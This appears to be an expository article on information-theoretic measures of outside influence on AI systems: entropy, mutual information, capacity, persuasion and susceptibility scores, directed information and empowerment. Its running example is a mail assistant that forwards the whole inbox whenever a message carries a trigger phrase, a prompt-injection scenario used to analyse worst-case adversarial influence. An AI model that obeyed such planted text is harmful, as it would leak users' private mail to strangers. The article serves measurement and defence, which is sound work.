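# Information-theoretic measures of how far external inputs can influence an AI system

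## The question and the basic quantities

Outside inputs change what an AI system does while it is in use. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, has formulas for how strongly one variable depends on another. Researchers have used these formulas to measure, in bits, how far outside inputs can influence an AI system's behaviour.

One example is an assistant that runs on a language model, a program that produces text or commands in response to text. It reads its user's mail, opens web pages and receives results from tools such as a calendar or a search engine. The assistant is the system, and the environment is everything outside it that can send it something. The input is what the environment sends, and the output is whatever the assistant then says or does. Strangers write much of the mail and most of the pages, so much of the input is untrusted, meaning that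 someone other than the user or operator may have written or altered it.

We can ask three separate questions about this assistant: how much information reaches it, how much of that information changes what it does, and how much an adversary who chooses the inputs could make it do. An assistant can receive a lot of information from a long article and still take the action it would have taken without it. It can also behave the same way for months until it receives a message containing a prompt injection, which is text that the system treats as an instruction even though it is only part of the material it reads. Observing the assistant during those months would not have revealed how much an adversary could make it do.

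### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Let X be the input and Y the output, both treated as random variables. The system is a channel, a rule p(y|x) that gives the probability of each output y for each input x. For each input, a deterministic program produces one output with probability 1. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

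In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of a random quantity, its average uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0, and n equally likely possibilities have log₂ n. Roughly, entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions that a good questioner needs to pin the value down. It gives a first answer to how much information reaches the assistant. Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English at about 50%, counting statistical structure over about eight letters. With 26 letters and a space that leaves some 2.4 bits per character, so a message of 1,000 characters holds about 2,400 bits. (Structure over longer distances would lower the figure.)

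The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. Subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) measures all the variation in the assistant's behavior, and H(Y|X) measures the part that comes from its own randomness. The difference, I(X;Y), is the variation associated with the input. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) also equals H(X) − H(X|Y), and its value alone doesn't indicate the direction of influence.

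Mutual information measures how much an input reduces uncertainty on average, so a single input can still increase uncertainty. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the example of a bit that equals 1 if at least one of two fair coin flips equals 1. The bit's entropy is about 0.81 bits. Learning that the first flip was 0 raises the uncertainty to a full bit, while learning that it was 1 removes all uncertainty. On average, learning the first flip lowers the uncertainty to half a bit. Similarly, an odd message can make an assistant's next action harder to predict, even though messages make its actions easier to predict on average.

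A second route to mutual information goes through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It isn't a distance, because the order matters. If P is a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads, D(P‖Q) is infinite, since a single tail rules Q out for good, whereas D(Q‖P) is 1 bit. Mutual information is the average, over inputs, of the divergence between what the system does on that input and what it does overall:

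I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) )

This form is better than the first for studying influence because it scores each input separately and weights each score by how often that input occurs.

Often one wants to hold something else fixed, such as the user's request Z. Conditional mutual information does that:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

It can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). Suppose users ask for a flight to some city, the assistant opens a page about that city, and it books the flight. Across many users the page and the booking vary together, so their mutual information is positive. Given the request, though, the page adds nothing, and the conditional figure is zero. For the opposite case, let the user have a private setting that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, let a web page contain an independent fair bit, and let the assistant forward a file only when the two match. The page alone tells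 an observer nothing about the action. For an observer who knows the setting, the page settles the action completely, and the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. (MIT OpenCourseWare gives the same construction with two coin flips and their sum.)

All these quantities depend on how often each input occurs. Capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value over all possible distributions of inputs:

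C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Shannon used a teletype to illustrate the difference between a channel's limit and its actual use. Each of the teletype's 32 symbols can carry 5 bits, but whether a given line reaches that rate depends on what people send over it. He also proved that a sender who encodes messages well can transmit at any rate below the channel's capacity, C, with as few errors as desired, and that no encoding achieves this above C.

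Channel capacity can be applied to the assistant by treating whoever chooses the inputs as a sender and whoever sees only the actions as an observer. Capacity is the most information, in bits per input, that the sender could convey to the observer. For a deterministic system whose inputs can lead to M different behaviours, it is log₂ M. Capacity therefore measures how many behaviours an adversary could choose among, which is close to the question of how much an adversary could make the system do but leaves out how bad each behaviour would be.

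### A mail assistant that obeys one phrase

Suppose an assistant archives every message it receives unless the message contains a certain phrase, in which case it forwards the whole inbox to the sender. One message in a hundred contains the phrase.

The output has two values, forward with probability 0.01 and archive with probability 0.99. The message settles the action, so H(Y|X) = 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the action:

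I(X;Y) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99

= 0.01 × 6.644 + 0.99 × 0.0145

≈ 0.081 bits per message

The second line is also the average of the divergences. A message with the phrase has a divergence of 6.64 bits, because it makes the assistant behave very differently from usual, and a message without it has a divergence of 0.0145 bits. Messages without the phrase are 99 times as common, so the average is low. If each message contained 2,400 bits, almost all of that information would have had no effect on what the assistant did.

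(The number 0.081 also appears in Shannon, in the opposite role. A line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong loses 81 bits a second to noise, which leaves 919. There the rare event is the loss, and here it is the signal.)

For the capacity, let the share of messages with the phrase be any number q. The assistant reacts to nothing else in a message, so the mutual information depends on q alone:

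I(X;Y) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂ (1−q)

The slope of this curve is log₂ [(1−q)/q], which is zero at q = ½. The value there is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1, so C = 1 bit per message.

| Share of messages with the phrase | Mutual information (bits per message) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.469 |
| 50% | 1 (the capacity) |
| 100% | 0 |

The assistant is the same in every row. The figure of 0.081 is for the assistant with the mail that happens to arrive, and the figure of 1 is for the assistant with the sender who could get the most information through it. The second figure is about twelve times the first because the phrase is rare in ordinary mail, but a sender can make it as common as they like.

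In the last row, the attacker puts the phrase in every message and obtains the inbox every time, but the mutual information is zero because the action no longer varies. Mutual information measures how much the output changes with the input over some range of inputs, not how often something bad happens. Neither figure depends on what the inbox contains, so both would be the same if the phrase only made the assistant mark a message with a star. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", but people disagree about whether a measure of influence can safely do the same.

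Suppose a language model responds to the phrase by forwarding the inbox nine times in ten and archiving the message otherwise. Forwarding then has probability 0.009, so H(Y) is about 0.074 bits. The assistant's own randomness accounts for 0.01 × 0.469, or about 0.005 bits, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.069 bits. The capacity falls by nearly a quarter, to about 0.76 bits, which a sender reaches by using the phrase in about 46% of messages. This drop hardly protects the user. If the assistant's choices are independent across messages, an attacker who sends the phrase twice succeeds at least once with probability 0.99.

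### The data-processing inequality

Inputs often pass through several steps before they affect anything. A program might summarise a web page, and the assistant might then act on the summary. Let X be the page, Y the summary and Z the action, and suppose that the action depends on the page only through the summary. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data-processing inequality: processing cannot add information about the source. The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that Y and Z together hold about X in two ways:

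I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Once the summary is known, the action provides no further information about the page, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, it follows that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

One narrow step limits how much information can pass through the whole chain, however complicated the other steps are. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies this to an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools. A fixed filter stands between the model and the computer's functions. It passes on a requested capability if that capability is on a declared list, and otherwise returns a refusal. With |D| capabilities on the list, the filter has at most |D| + 1 possible results, so at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits get through per call. For ten capabilities that is 3.46 bits, whatever the web page contains and however the model works inside.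 The bound covers only the name of the capability. A call that sends mail also has an address and a text, and if those pass the filter too, they can carry far more than 3.46 bits.

The inequality does not apply if information can bypass the narrow step. If an assistant receives the summary but can also open the page itself, the page, summary and assistant do not form a chain, and the summary no longer limits how much the page can influence the assistant.

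Noise can tighten the bound. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a step that flips a binary value with probability δ passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information it receives. With an error rate of one in ten, at most 64% gets through each step, and about 11% gets through five. Real agents that pass text to one another don't behave like this model, since they can repeat and restate things, which helps information survive noise.

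### Choices that come before any count

Anyone who reports a number of bits has already made several choices, and a different choice can change the number a great deal.

These measures depend on a boundary between the system and its environment. For example, an assistant may keep notes in a file and read them later. The file is memory if it counts as part of the system, but if it counts as part of the environment, every note read from it is an input, including one that a web page led the assistant to write last week.

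Mutual information measures different things depending on the variables chosen, as two recent papers on agents show. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) takes an observation S, an action A and an outcome S′, and divides I(S,A;S′) by the sum of their entropies. The ratio measures how well observation and action together predict the outcome. I(S;A) would measure how much the observation influences the action, but it does not appear in the numerator. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) concerns the information about the world contained in an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. A policy could contain a lot of this information even if the agent ignores every message a stranger sends it.

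Measuring average influence requires a probability distribution over inputs. Past mail can supply one, but an attacker has no reason to follow it. Measuring worst-case influence requires only a set of allowed inputs. If a spam filter removes every message containing the phrase that triggers forwarding, no allowed input triggers it, and the mail assistant's capacity drops from 1 bit to 0.

The result depends just as much on what counts as output. If the output is only the choice between "archive" and "forward", the mutual information is at most 1 bit. If it also includes a reply that quotes the message, the mutual information can reach thousands of bits, even though the inbox is in no more danger. By the data-processing inequality, a coarser description of the output never gives a larger value.

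Finally, the measured influence depends on the time window. A hundred messages allow up to 100 bits through the mail assistant, and eight calls through Metere's filter with ten capabilities allow 11⁸ sequences, about 214 million, or 27.7 bits. Adding per-step figures works only if the steps don't interact. A message can plant a rule that takes effect the next day, and if the window ended with the reply to that message, its measured influence would be zero.

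### Competing answers

Researchers have used these quantities to build several measures of influence. Some measure average influence by computing the mutual information between a language model's answer and its context, the text supplied with the question. For systems that observe and act in turn, others use directed information, which adds up, over all steps, how much one sequence so far reduces uncertainty about the next element of the other, given that other's past. Computer-security researchers mostly want a worst case, and use capacity or min-entropy leakage, a measure of how much an output helps someone guess the input in one try. Because two things can vary together without either affecting the other, researchers who study causation set the input themselves and observe the output. In privacy research, differential privacy limits the factor by which changing a single record in a data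 set can change the probability of any result. Some critics doubt that bits are the right unit, since a single bit can determine whether a system archives a message or hands over an inbox.

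## Average dependence: mutual information between context and answer

The simplest way to measure outside influence on a language model is to compute the mutual information between its context and its answer. This treats the model as a channel, so it doesn't require knowing how the model works inside, or deciding in advance which answer is right or how a context should change the answer. Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent, so the measure covers every kind of dependence, including kinds nobody thought to test for.

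Mutual information also reflects changes in probability that don't change the model's preferred answer. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a context that lowers the probability of a model's preferred answer from 95% to 51%. The model still prefers that answer, so comparing only preferred answers would show no influence. If all the other answers are treated as one alternative, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one is about 1.16 bits.

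A model is useful only if its answers depend on its prompts, so a high value isn't bad in itself. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, argue that if a prompt carries too little information about the task, some error is unavoidable however capable the model is. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) treats the mutual information between prompt and response as a measure of how well a model captures the connection between them. The right amount of dependence varies with the task. For example, a model should depend heavily on an article when summarising it, but less so when checking its claims.

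### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, turned this idea into two scores. Take a question q and put a context c in front of it. The persuasion score of the context is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a|c,q) log [ p(a|c,q) / p(a|q) ]

where the sum runs over all answers a. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answers with that context and its answers to the question in general. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score over contexts:

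χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q) = I(C;A|q)

The second equality is the divergence form of mutual information, with the question held fixed. (Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

Suppose the question is whether a museum opens on Mondays, and the model reads one of two pages first. Three times in four it reads a history of the museum, and then it answers yes with probability 0.9. One time in four it reads a notice that the museum closes on Mondays, and then it answers yes with probability 0.1. Over all pages it answers yes with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The scores are

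history: 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168 bits

notice: 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.7) + 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.146 bits

susceptibility: 0.75 × 0.168 + 0.25 × 1.146 ≈ 0.412 bits

Subtracting entropies gives the same result. The answer's entropy is 0.881 bits when the page the model read is unknown and 0.469 bits when it is known, a difference of 0.412 bits.

The average score equals the mutual information only if p(a|q) is the average over contexts, here 0.7, which may differ from the model's answer probability with no context. Suppose the model answers yes with probability 0.8 when it has no context. Using that probability as the baseline gives an average divergence of 0.453 bits, which is 0.041 bits more than the mutual information. The excess is the divergence of the 70% average from the 80% baseline, and it appears whenever the two differ.

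The choice of baseline matters most when every context shifts the answer in the same direction. If all the pages carried the notice, the answer would no longer vary with the page, so the susceptibility would be zero. Yet the notice would have moved the model from 80% yes to 10%, a divergence of 1.65 bits from the answer without context. The baseline without context shows whether reading the web changes the model's answers at all, while the average shows how much the answer depends on which page the model reads.

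*A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (Cukier, 2026) also derives the standard upper bound on the score, which is that the conditional mutual information between the text before a query and the text after it can't exceed the entropy of either text, given the query. The score for a yes-no question therefore can't exceed 1 bit, and the score for a sample of 600 equally likely contexts can't exceed log₂ 600, or about 9.2 bits, however strongly the model reacts.

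A score of zero can mean two things. The next word may be the same whatever came earlier, as with "diem" after "Carpe". Or the next word may vary, but not in a way that earlier text helps predict. After "looked" it might be "up", "down" or "sideways", and knowing whether the sentence began with "he" or "they" doesn't help predict which. Cukier separates the two cases by checking whether the query alone determines what follows. For an AI system, the first case is a model that always gives the same answer, and the second is a model whose answers vary for reasons unrelated to the context.

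### Experiments on the Pythia models

Earlier researchers mostly gave a model a false statement and counted how often it kept its original answer. Du and colleagues objected that this produces a single number for the whole model rather than one for each context or question. The count also covers only contexts that contradict the model's original answer, although a context can also make that answer more probable.

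They took 122 relations, such as "capital of", from YAGO, a large database of facts. For each relation, they collected 100 entities, half of them real and half invented by GPT-4, and wrote 600 contexts from templates. Some contexts stated a fact plainly, some added "definitely", and some denied it. Each entity appeared in six of these contexts. The questions were either open ("What is the capital of Slovenia?") or closed, with a yes-or-no answer. They tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

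A model can give infinitely many answers, so Du and colleagues used only the probabilities of the answer's first token, which is a word or piece of a word. This takes little compute but loses information. If a context changes the answer from "New York" to "New Delhi", and both begin with the token for "New", the first token doesn't show the change.

Du and colleagues tested the persuasion score by checking whether contexts whose answer the model adopted scored higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the difference was statistically significant for 59% of open queries but only 34% of closed ones. They called the second figure surprising and suspect that single words influence the model's answers to closed queries, so that "not" makes "No" more likely whatever the sentence is about.

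Part of the explanation may be that the score measures how much a context shifts the probabilities of the answers, but not in which direction. In the museum example, a page that raised the probability of yes from 70% to 90% scored 0.168 bits, and a page that lowered it from 70% to about 47% would score the same. The original answer to every closed question was yes, so a context could score high just by raising the probability of yes, without changing any answer.

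*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much closer a context moves a model to a chosen target answer. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the target's probability, which is negative if the context moves the model away from the target. Other versions give partial credit for near misses, so that a film rating of 8 counts as closer to 9 than a rating of 3 does. On Qwen 2.5 models, one negative review among nine positive ones moved the ratings more when it came first or last than when it came in the middle, a pattern that did not show up in the models' top answers. The drawbacks are that someone has to name a target and list the possible answers, and that the score is not in bits, unlike mutual information.

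Another variant, still measured in bits, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses to compare the answer distributions before and after persuasion. It averages how far each distribution lies from their midpoint. This is also a mutual information. If a fair coin decides whether the model sees the persuasive text, the divergence is the information that the answer carries about the coin flip, so it never exceeds 1 bit. It also doesn't show which way the text shifted the answers.

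The clearest result in the Pythia experiments was that contexts naming the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than contexts that didn't, for 95% to 100% of open queries and 83% to 100% of closed ones, depending on the model. This is the expected result, so it is a useful check on the score. The gap grew with model size. Adding "definitely" made contexts more persuasive mainly for closed queries. Denials had significantly different scores from plain statements for most queries, but they were more persuasive for some and less persuasive for others.

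The team also expected a model to be harder to sway about things that appeared often in its training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open queries and 61 of the 122 closed ones. The smallest model showed no difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities. The more often an entity and its answer appeared near each other in the training text, the lower the susceptibility tended to be, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. The upper limit fell more clearly, as rare pairs had both high and low scores while common pairs had mostly low ones. Familiarity therefore roughly limits how high susceptibility can be but predicts its value poorly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a later study of conflicts between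 context and memory, adapts the persuasion score and also reports that a fact's popularity is not the best predictor of whether a context will sway a model.

### A cheaper approximation from Fisher information

Scoring one question against 600 contexts takes 600 runs of the model. Liu and colleagues looked for a faster method that needs no contexts.

A language model first converts its text into a long list of numbers, θ. Adding a context changes this list by some amount δ. For small changes, the divergence between the answers before and after is approximately

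D ≈ ½ δᵀ J δ

where J is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the answer probabilities respond to small changes in θ. Averaging over contexts requires only the mean m and the covariance S of the changes:

χ(q) ≈ ½ [ Tr(S J) + mᵀ J m ]

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Liu and colleagues then assume that the changes average to zero and spread equally in every direction, so m = 0 and S is the identity matrix. Dropping the factor of ½ leaves the Fisher susceptibility, Tr(J), which they compute from the gradients of the most probable next tokens.

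This was 70 times as fast as sampling 256 contexts and 30 times as fast as sampling 128. For LLaMA-3-8B models, 48,800 questions took 20 minutes instead of 10 hours.

Fisher susceptibility agrees moderately with the sampled score. For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation was 0.76 on open questions and 0.47 on closed ones. Across the fourteen models tested, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 on open questions and from 0.18 to 0.47 on closed ones. Pooling the two kinds gives higher correlations, between 0.56 and 0.77, but open questions score much higher than closed ones on both measures, which raises the correlation by itself. The values also differ in size. In one comparison, the sampled scores were 0.27 and 1.05, while the Fisher scores were 0.04 and 0.14. Fisher susceptibility can therefore help rank questions, but its values can't be read as bits.

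The Fisher score also failed to reproduce the effect of familiarity. It was about the same for real and invented entities, while the sampled score was slightly but consistently lower for real ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the changes may be the cause. That seems likely, because the assumptions remove everything specific to the contexts. A sentence about Slovenia's capital isn't a small random disturbance, and Tr(J) would be the same whatever contexts people actually put before the question. The derivation also measures each change from the question without context, so it approximates the average divergence from the no-context answer distribution. This exceeds the mutual information unless that distribution equals the answer distribution averaged over contexts.

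The sampled scores suggest that scale alone doesn't make a model harder to influence. The average score was 0.30 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.34 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Instruction training raised the average from 0.34 to 0.57 for LLaMA-2-7B but only from 0.37 to 0.39 for LLaMA-3-8B. These increases fit the aim of such training, which is to make models use what the prompt contains.

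### Features that should make no difference

A susceptibility score is hard to judge without knowing how high it should be. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, avoided this problem by testing features of the context that should have no influence, so the correct score is zero.

They gave a model a sentence with a missing pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash", and asked it to choose "he" or "she". Nothing in the sentence indicates the customer's gender. They then added a sentence before it that used a pronoun for the technician. This pronoun is irrelevant to the customer's gender, so changing it from "he" to "she" should not affect the choice. The team used 360 sentence templates and at least 200 valid answers per setting, on five open models: gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and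 Qwen 2.5 7B.

For each model, they estimated the mutual information, in bits, between its choice and several features of the prompt. Without the extra sentence, cultural stereotypes about the person's role carried some information about the choice, but generally less than the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns. With the extra sentence, the irrelevant pronoun became the most informative feature for most of the models, especially gpt-oss-20b. Even for Llama, where the effect was weakest, the irrelevant pronoun carried more information than the stereotypes did. The choices of four of the five models correlated significantly with stereotypes without the extra sentence, but adding it weakened or eliminated the correlation. Testing only isolated sentences would therefore have measured a bias that mostly disappears in longer text, and would have missed the influence of the irrelevant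 pronoun.

Kumar and colleagues chose the first pronoun, so the association can't come from a hidden cause affecting both pronouns. But the models may have misinterpreted the sentences. When asked which person the blank referred to, they answered correctly between 45% and 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A model that confuses the technician with the customer might copy the pronoun because of that error. The first pronoun still influences the second in that case, but the remedy might be to improve the model's comprehension rather than reduce its attention to context.

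The team also reports that 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, show a dependence that shifts in each pronoun's own frequency cannot explain. Their test compares how the two pronouns vary together when the sentences swap places, then subtracts the change in each pronoun's average. However, the appendix computes this joint term as the product of the two separate averages, which means the test can never be positive. The percentages must therefore come from some other calculation, and until it is clear, they deserve less weight than the mutual information estimates.

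Other recent work finds similar sensitivity without measuring it in bits. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the template around a question typically has more effect than the question itself on the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares 50 open models under small template changes and finds that no model family is consistently best.

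The largest model in the pronoun study has about 22 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems of 2026. The method could still be used on those systems, because Kumar and colleagues needed only repeated answers, which an outsider can collect from any model that takes prompts. The persuasion score requires the probability of every possible next token.

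### Which contexts to count

As with the mail assistant, these scores depend on which inputs the researcher includes and how often each occurs. In the museum example, the two pages can keep exactly the same effect on the model while their shares change:

| Share of pages with the notice | Persuasion score of the notice (bits) | Susceptibility of the question (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.44 | 0.025 |
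| 25% | 1.15 | 0.412 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.0005 | 0.025 |

Even a single page's score depends on the other pages, because they set the average it is measured against. The same notice scores as very persuasive when it is rare and hardly persuasive when nearly every page carries it.

The same objection applies to the published scores. Du and colleagues gave their 600 contexts equal weight, but only six named the entity in any given question, so 99% of the weight in their susceptibility scores went to contexts that didn't mention it. Liu and colleagues used 8 relevant contexts out of 256, or 4 out of 128, which is about 3%. Neither share is based on data about what people put in prompts, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that their contexts may not represent all applications.

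An auditor of ordinary use, however, wants the score to depend on the mix. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications needs to know what affects the model's decisions on the applications it actually receives. If the bank draws its contexts from its own records, a feature that affects one decision in ten thousand adds far less to the score than one that affects every tenth decision. Weighting all imaginable applications equally would hide that difference.

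Such an audit can turn up features that nobody had listed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for attributes that shift models' decisions in tasks including loan approval and university admissions. The search recovered known biases by gender and race, and found others by fluency and formality of writing. Every model tested was influenced by attributes that its written reasoning didn't mention, so reading the reasoning would not have been enough to find them. Once the search has identified which attributes matter, mutual information over the bank's own records would measure how much each one matters across its applicants.

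The defence holds only while future inputs resemble the recorded ones. Applicants who learn that formal writing helps will write more formally, and the weights based on past applications will be wrong. A low average over last year's applications also doesn't limit how much a hostile application can influence the answer, so security researchers look for the worst case instead.

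## Directed information: influence over a continuing interaction

When a language model answers a single question, the context comes before the answer, so the context can influence the answer but not the reverse. An agent that keeps working also affects what it reads next. Suppose an assistant types a query into a search engine, and the results page repeats the query at the top. What the assistant wrote then shares a lot of information with what it read, even if it ignored the page.

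In the simplest case, an agent emits a fresh random bit at each of n steps, and the environment echoes it back. The actions and observations are identical, so their mutual information is n bits. But the observations don't influence the agent, which would have emitted the same bits if the environment had sent back only zeros. Mutual information is symmetric, so it would also be n bits if the environment sent the random bits and the agent copied them.

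### Splitting mutual information by direction

Let Aᵢ be the system's action at step i, and Oᵢ the observation that the environment then returns. Write Aⁱ for the first i actions and Oⁱ for the first i observations. The directed information from actions to observations is

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹)

Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next observation, for someone who already knows the earlier observations. In the other direction, the sum is

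I(Oⁿ → Aⁿ) = Σ I(Oⁱ⁻¹; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹)

This sum stops at Oⁱ⁻¹ because observation i arrives only after action i. In the echo example, each action is a fresh random bit that earlier observations don't help predict, so the flow into the agent is zero. Each action determines the observation that follows it, so the flow out of the agent is n bits.

The two flows always add up to the mutual information:

I(Aⁿ; Oⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) + I(Oⁿ → Aⁿ)

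To prove this conservation law, add one step at a time. The new action can share information with the earlier observations, and the new observation can share information with all the actions:

I(Aⁿ; Oⁿ) = I(Aⁿ⁻¹; Oⁿ⁻¹) + I(Oⁿ⁻¹; Aₙ | Aⁿ⁻¹) + I(Aⁿ; Oₙ | Oⁿ⁻¹)

The second term on the right is the last term of the flow into the system, and the third is the last term of the flow out. Repeating the step down to n = 1 gives the law. Four ways of exchanging random bits over ten steps show how the total divides:

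| What happens over ten steps | Mutual information | System to environment | Environment to system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment repeats the system's bits | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The system repeats the environment's bits one step later | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The environment repeats for five steps, then the system does | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Neither reacts to the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A system that repeats what it hears loses one bit, because it has no time to act on the last observation.)

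*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the engineer Hans Marko, who wanted to describe dialogue mathematically, with each party having its own source of unpredictability. In 1973 he divided each party's behaviour into a part that the other's past helps to predict and a "free" part that neither past predicts. He tried this on two monkeys and found two patterns. In the pattern he called the dictator, the monkey with more free behaviour also had more influence on the other. In the one he called the hero, the two had about equal freedom but unequal influence. James Massey gave directed information its present form in 1990 and used it to bound how fast a sender can transmit when the receiver's replies reach the sender.

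In repeated bets on a horse race, directed information equals the extra growth rate of a gambler's wealth from side information that arrives before each race, as Tsur and colleagues explain. Similarly, suppose a gambler bets on an assistant's next action after seeing its incoming mail. If the directed information is one bit per step, this gambler's wealth doubles at every step, on average, relative to that of an equally skilled gambler who can't see the mail.

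Mutual information would overstate the value of the mail, since some of the mail only reflects what the assistant did earlier. *More Interactions Make Communications More Efficient* (2026) makes the same point about devices that send each other compressed data. It adds that a conditional mutual information limited to the present step understates influence because it misses delayed effects.

### Transfer entropy and the length of memory

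Directed information conditions on everything since the start, which soon becomes impractical. In 2000 Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure that needs less history. Researchers had often computed the mutual information between one signal and a delayed copy of another, and he objected that this can't separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or common inputs. His transfer entropy conditions on the receiver's own recent past. For a system that observes and acts, it is

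T = I(O[t−k … t−1]; Aₜ | A[t−l … t−1])

where k and l are the numbers of past observations and past actions that the researcher includes. It is one term of directed information with the history cut short.

Truncating the history can make transfer entropy positive even when the observations have no influence. Suppose an assistant picks its first two actions at random and then always repeats what it did two steps ago, while the environment echoes every action. The observations never affect what the assistant does. But if the researcher includes two past observations and only one past action, the observation from two steps ago predicts the next action perfectly, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit. Including a second past action brings it to zero.

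For a language model, the context window (the stretch of text the model can process at once) is a natural limit on how much history to include, since text outside it can't directly affect the next token. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) therefore treats transfer entropy over that window as the practical version of directed information, which it equates with transfer entropy over an unlimited window. The context window is too short for an agent that keeps notes in a file, because a note can bring back a message that left the context long ago.

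Both measures concern prediction, so the gambler in the example profits just as much if the mail and the action merely share a common cause. *Information Flows?* (2015) goes further, arguing that transfer entropy can attribute influence to a single source even when it can't be traced to any one place.

### Empowerment

Roboticists took up the flow from actions to observations before anyone named the flow in the other direction. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the most information that a sequence of n actions can carry into the observation that follows it:

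empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Oₙ)

Empowerment is a channel capacity, with the agent's actions as input and the world as the channel. Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In the open, it can reach five squares with one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The calculation doesn't involve a goal. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable futures the agent can choose among, and researchers have used it as a drive for agents that receive no reward.

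The robot must commit to all n actions in advance. Real agents observe before they act, and mutual information then fails as it did in the echo example, because an agent that copied its surroundings would seem to control them. In his 2011 doctoral thesis, Philippe Capdepuy therefore replaced mutual information with directed information and took the maximum over agents that react to what they observe. He also distinguished potential flow, the maximum over everything an agent with a given body could do, from actual flow, which depends on the policy the agent follows. For example, a driver who never turns the wheel has a great deal of potential influence over the car's position but no actual influence.

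### Plasticity: the flow into the agent

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, turned the definition round to ask how far an agent's observations can shape its actions. They first needed a measure for arbitrary stretches of time, since directed information compares two sequences of equal length that both begin at the start. Their generalized directed information takes observations from step a to step b and actions from step c to step d:

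I(O[a…b] → A[c…d]) = Σ I( O[a…min(b,i)] ; Aᵢ | O[1…a−1], A[1…i−1] )

where i runs from the larger of a and c up to d. (This version lets observation i precede action i. If actions come first, the observations stop one step earlier.) With both windows set to the whole interaction, it reduces to ordinary directed information, and it obeys a similar conservation law. The conditioning removes what happened before the window, so an early event that caused both a later observation and a later action doesn't count as influence between them.

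With separate windows, a researcher can ask how much Monday's mail affects what an assistant does on Friday. If the mail contains one fair bit that determines Friday's action, and nothing the assistant did in between reveals that bit, the answer is 1 bit.

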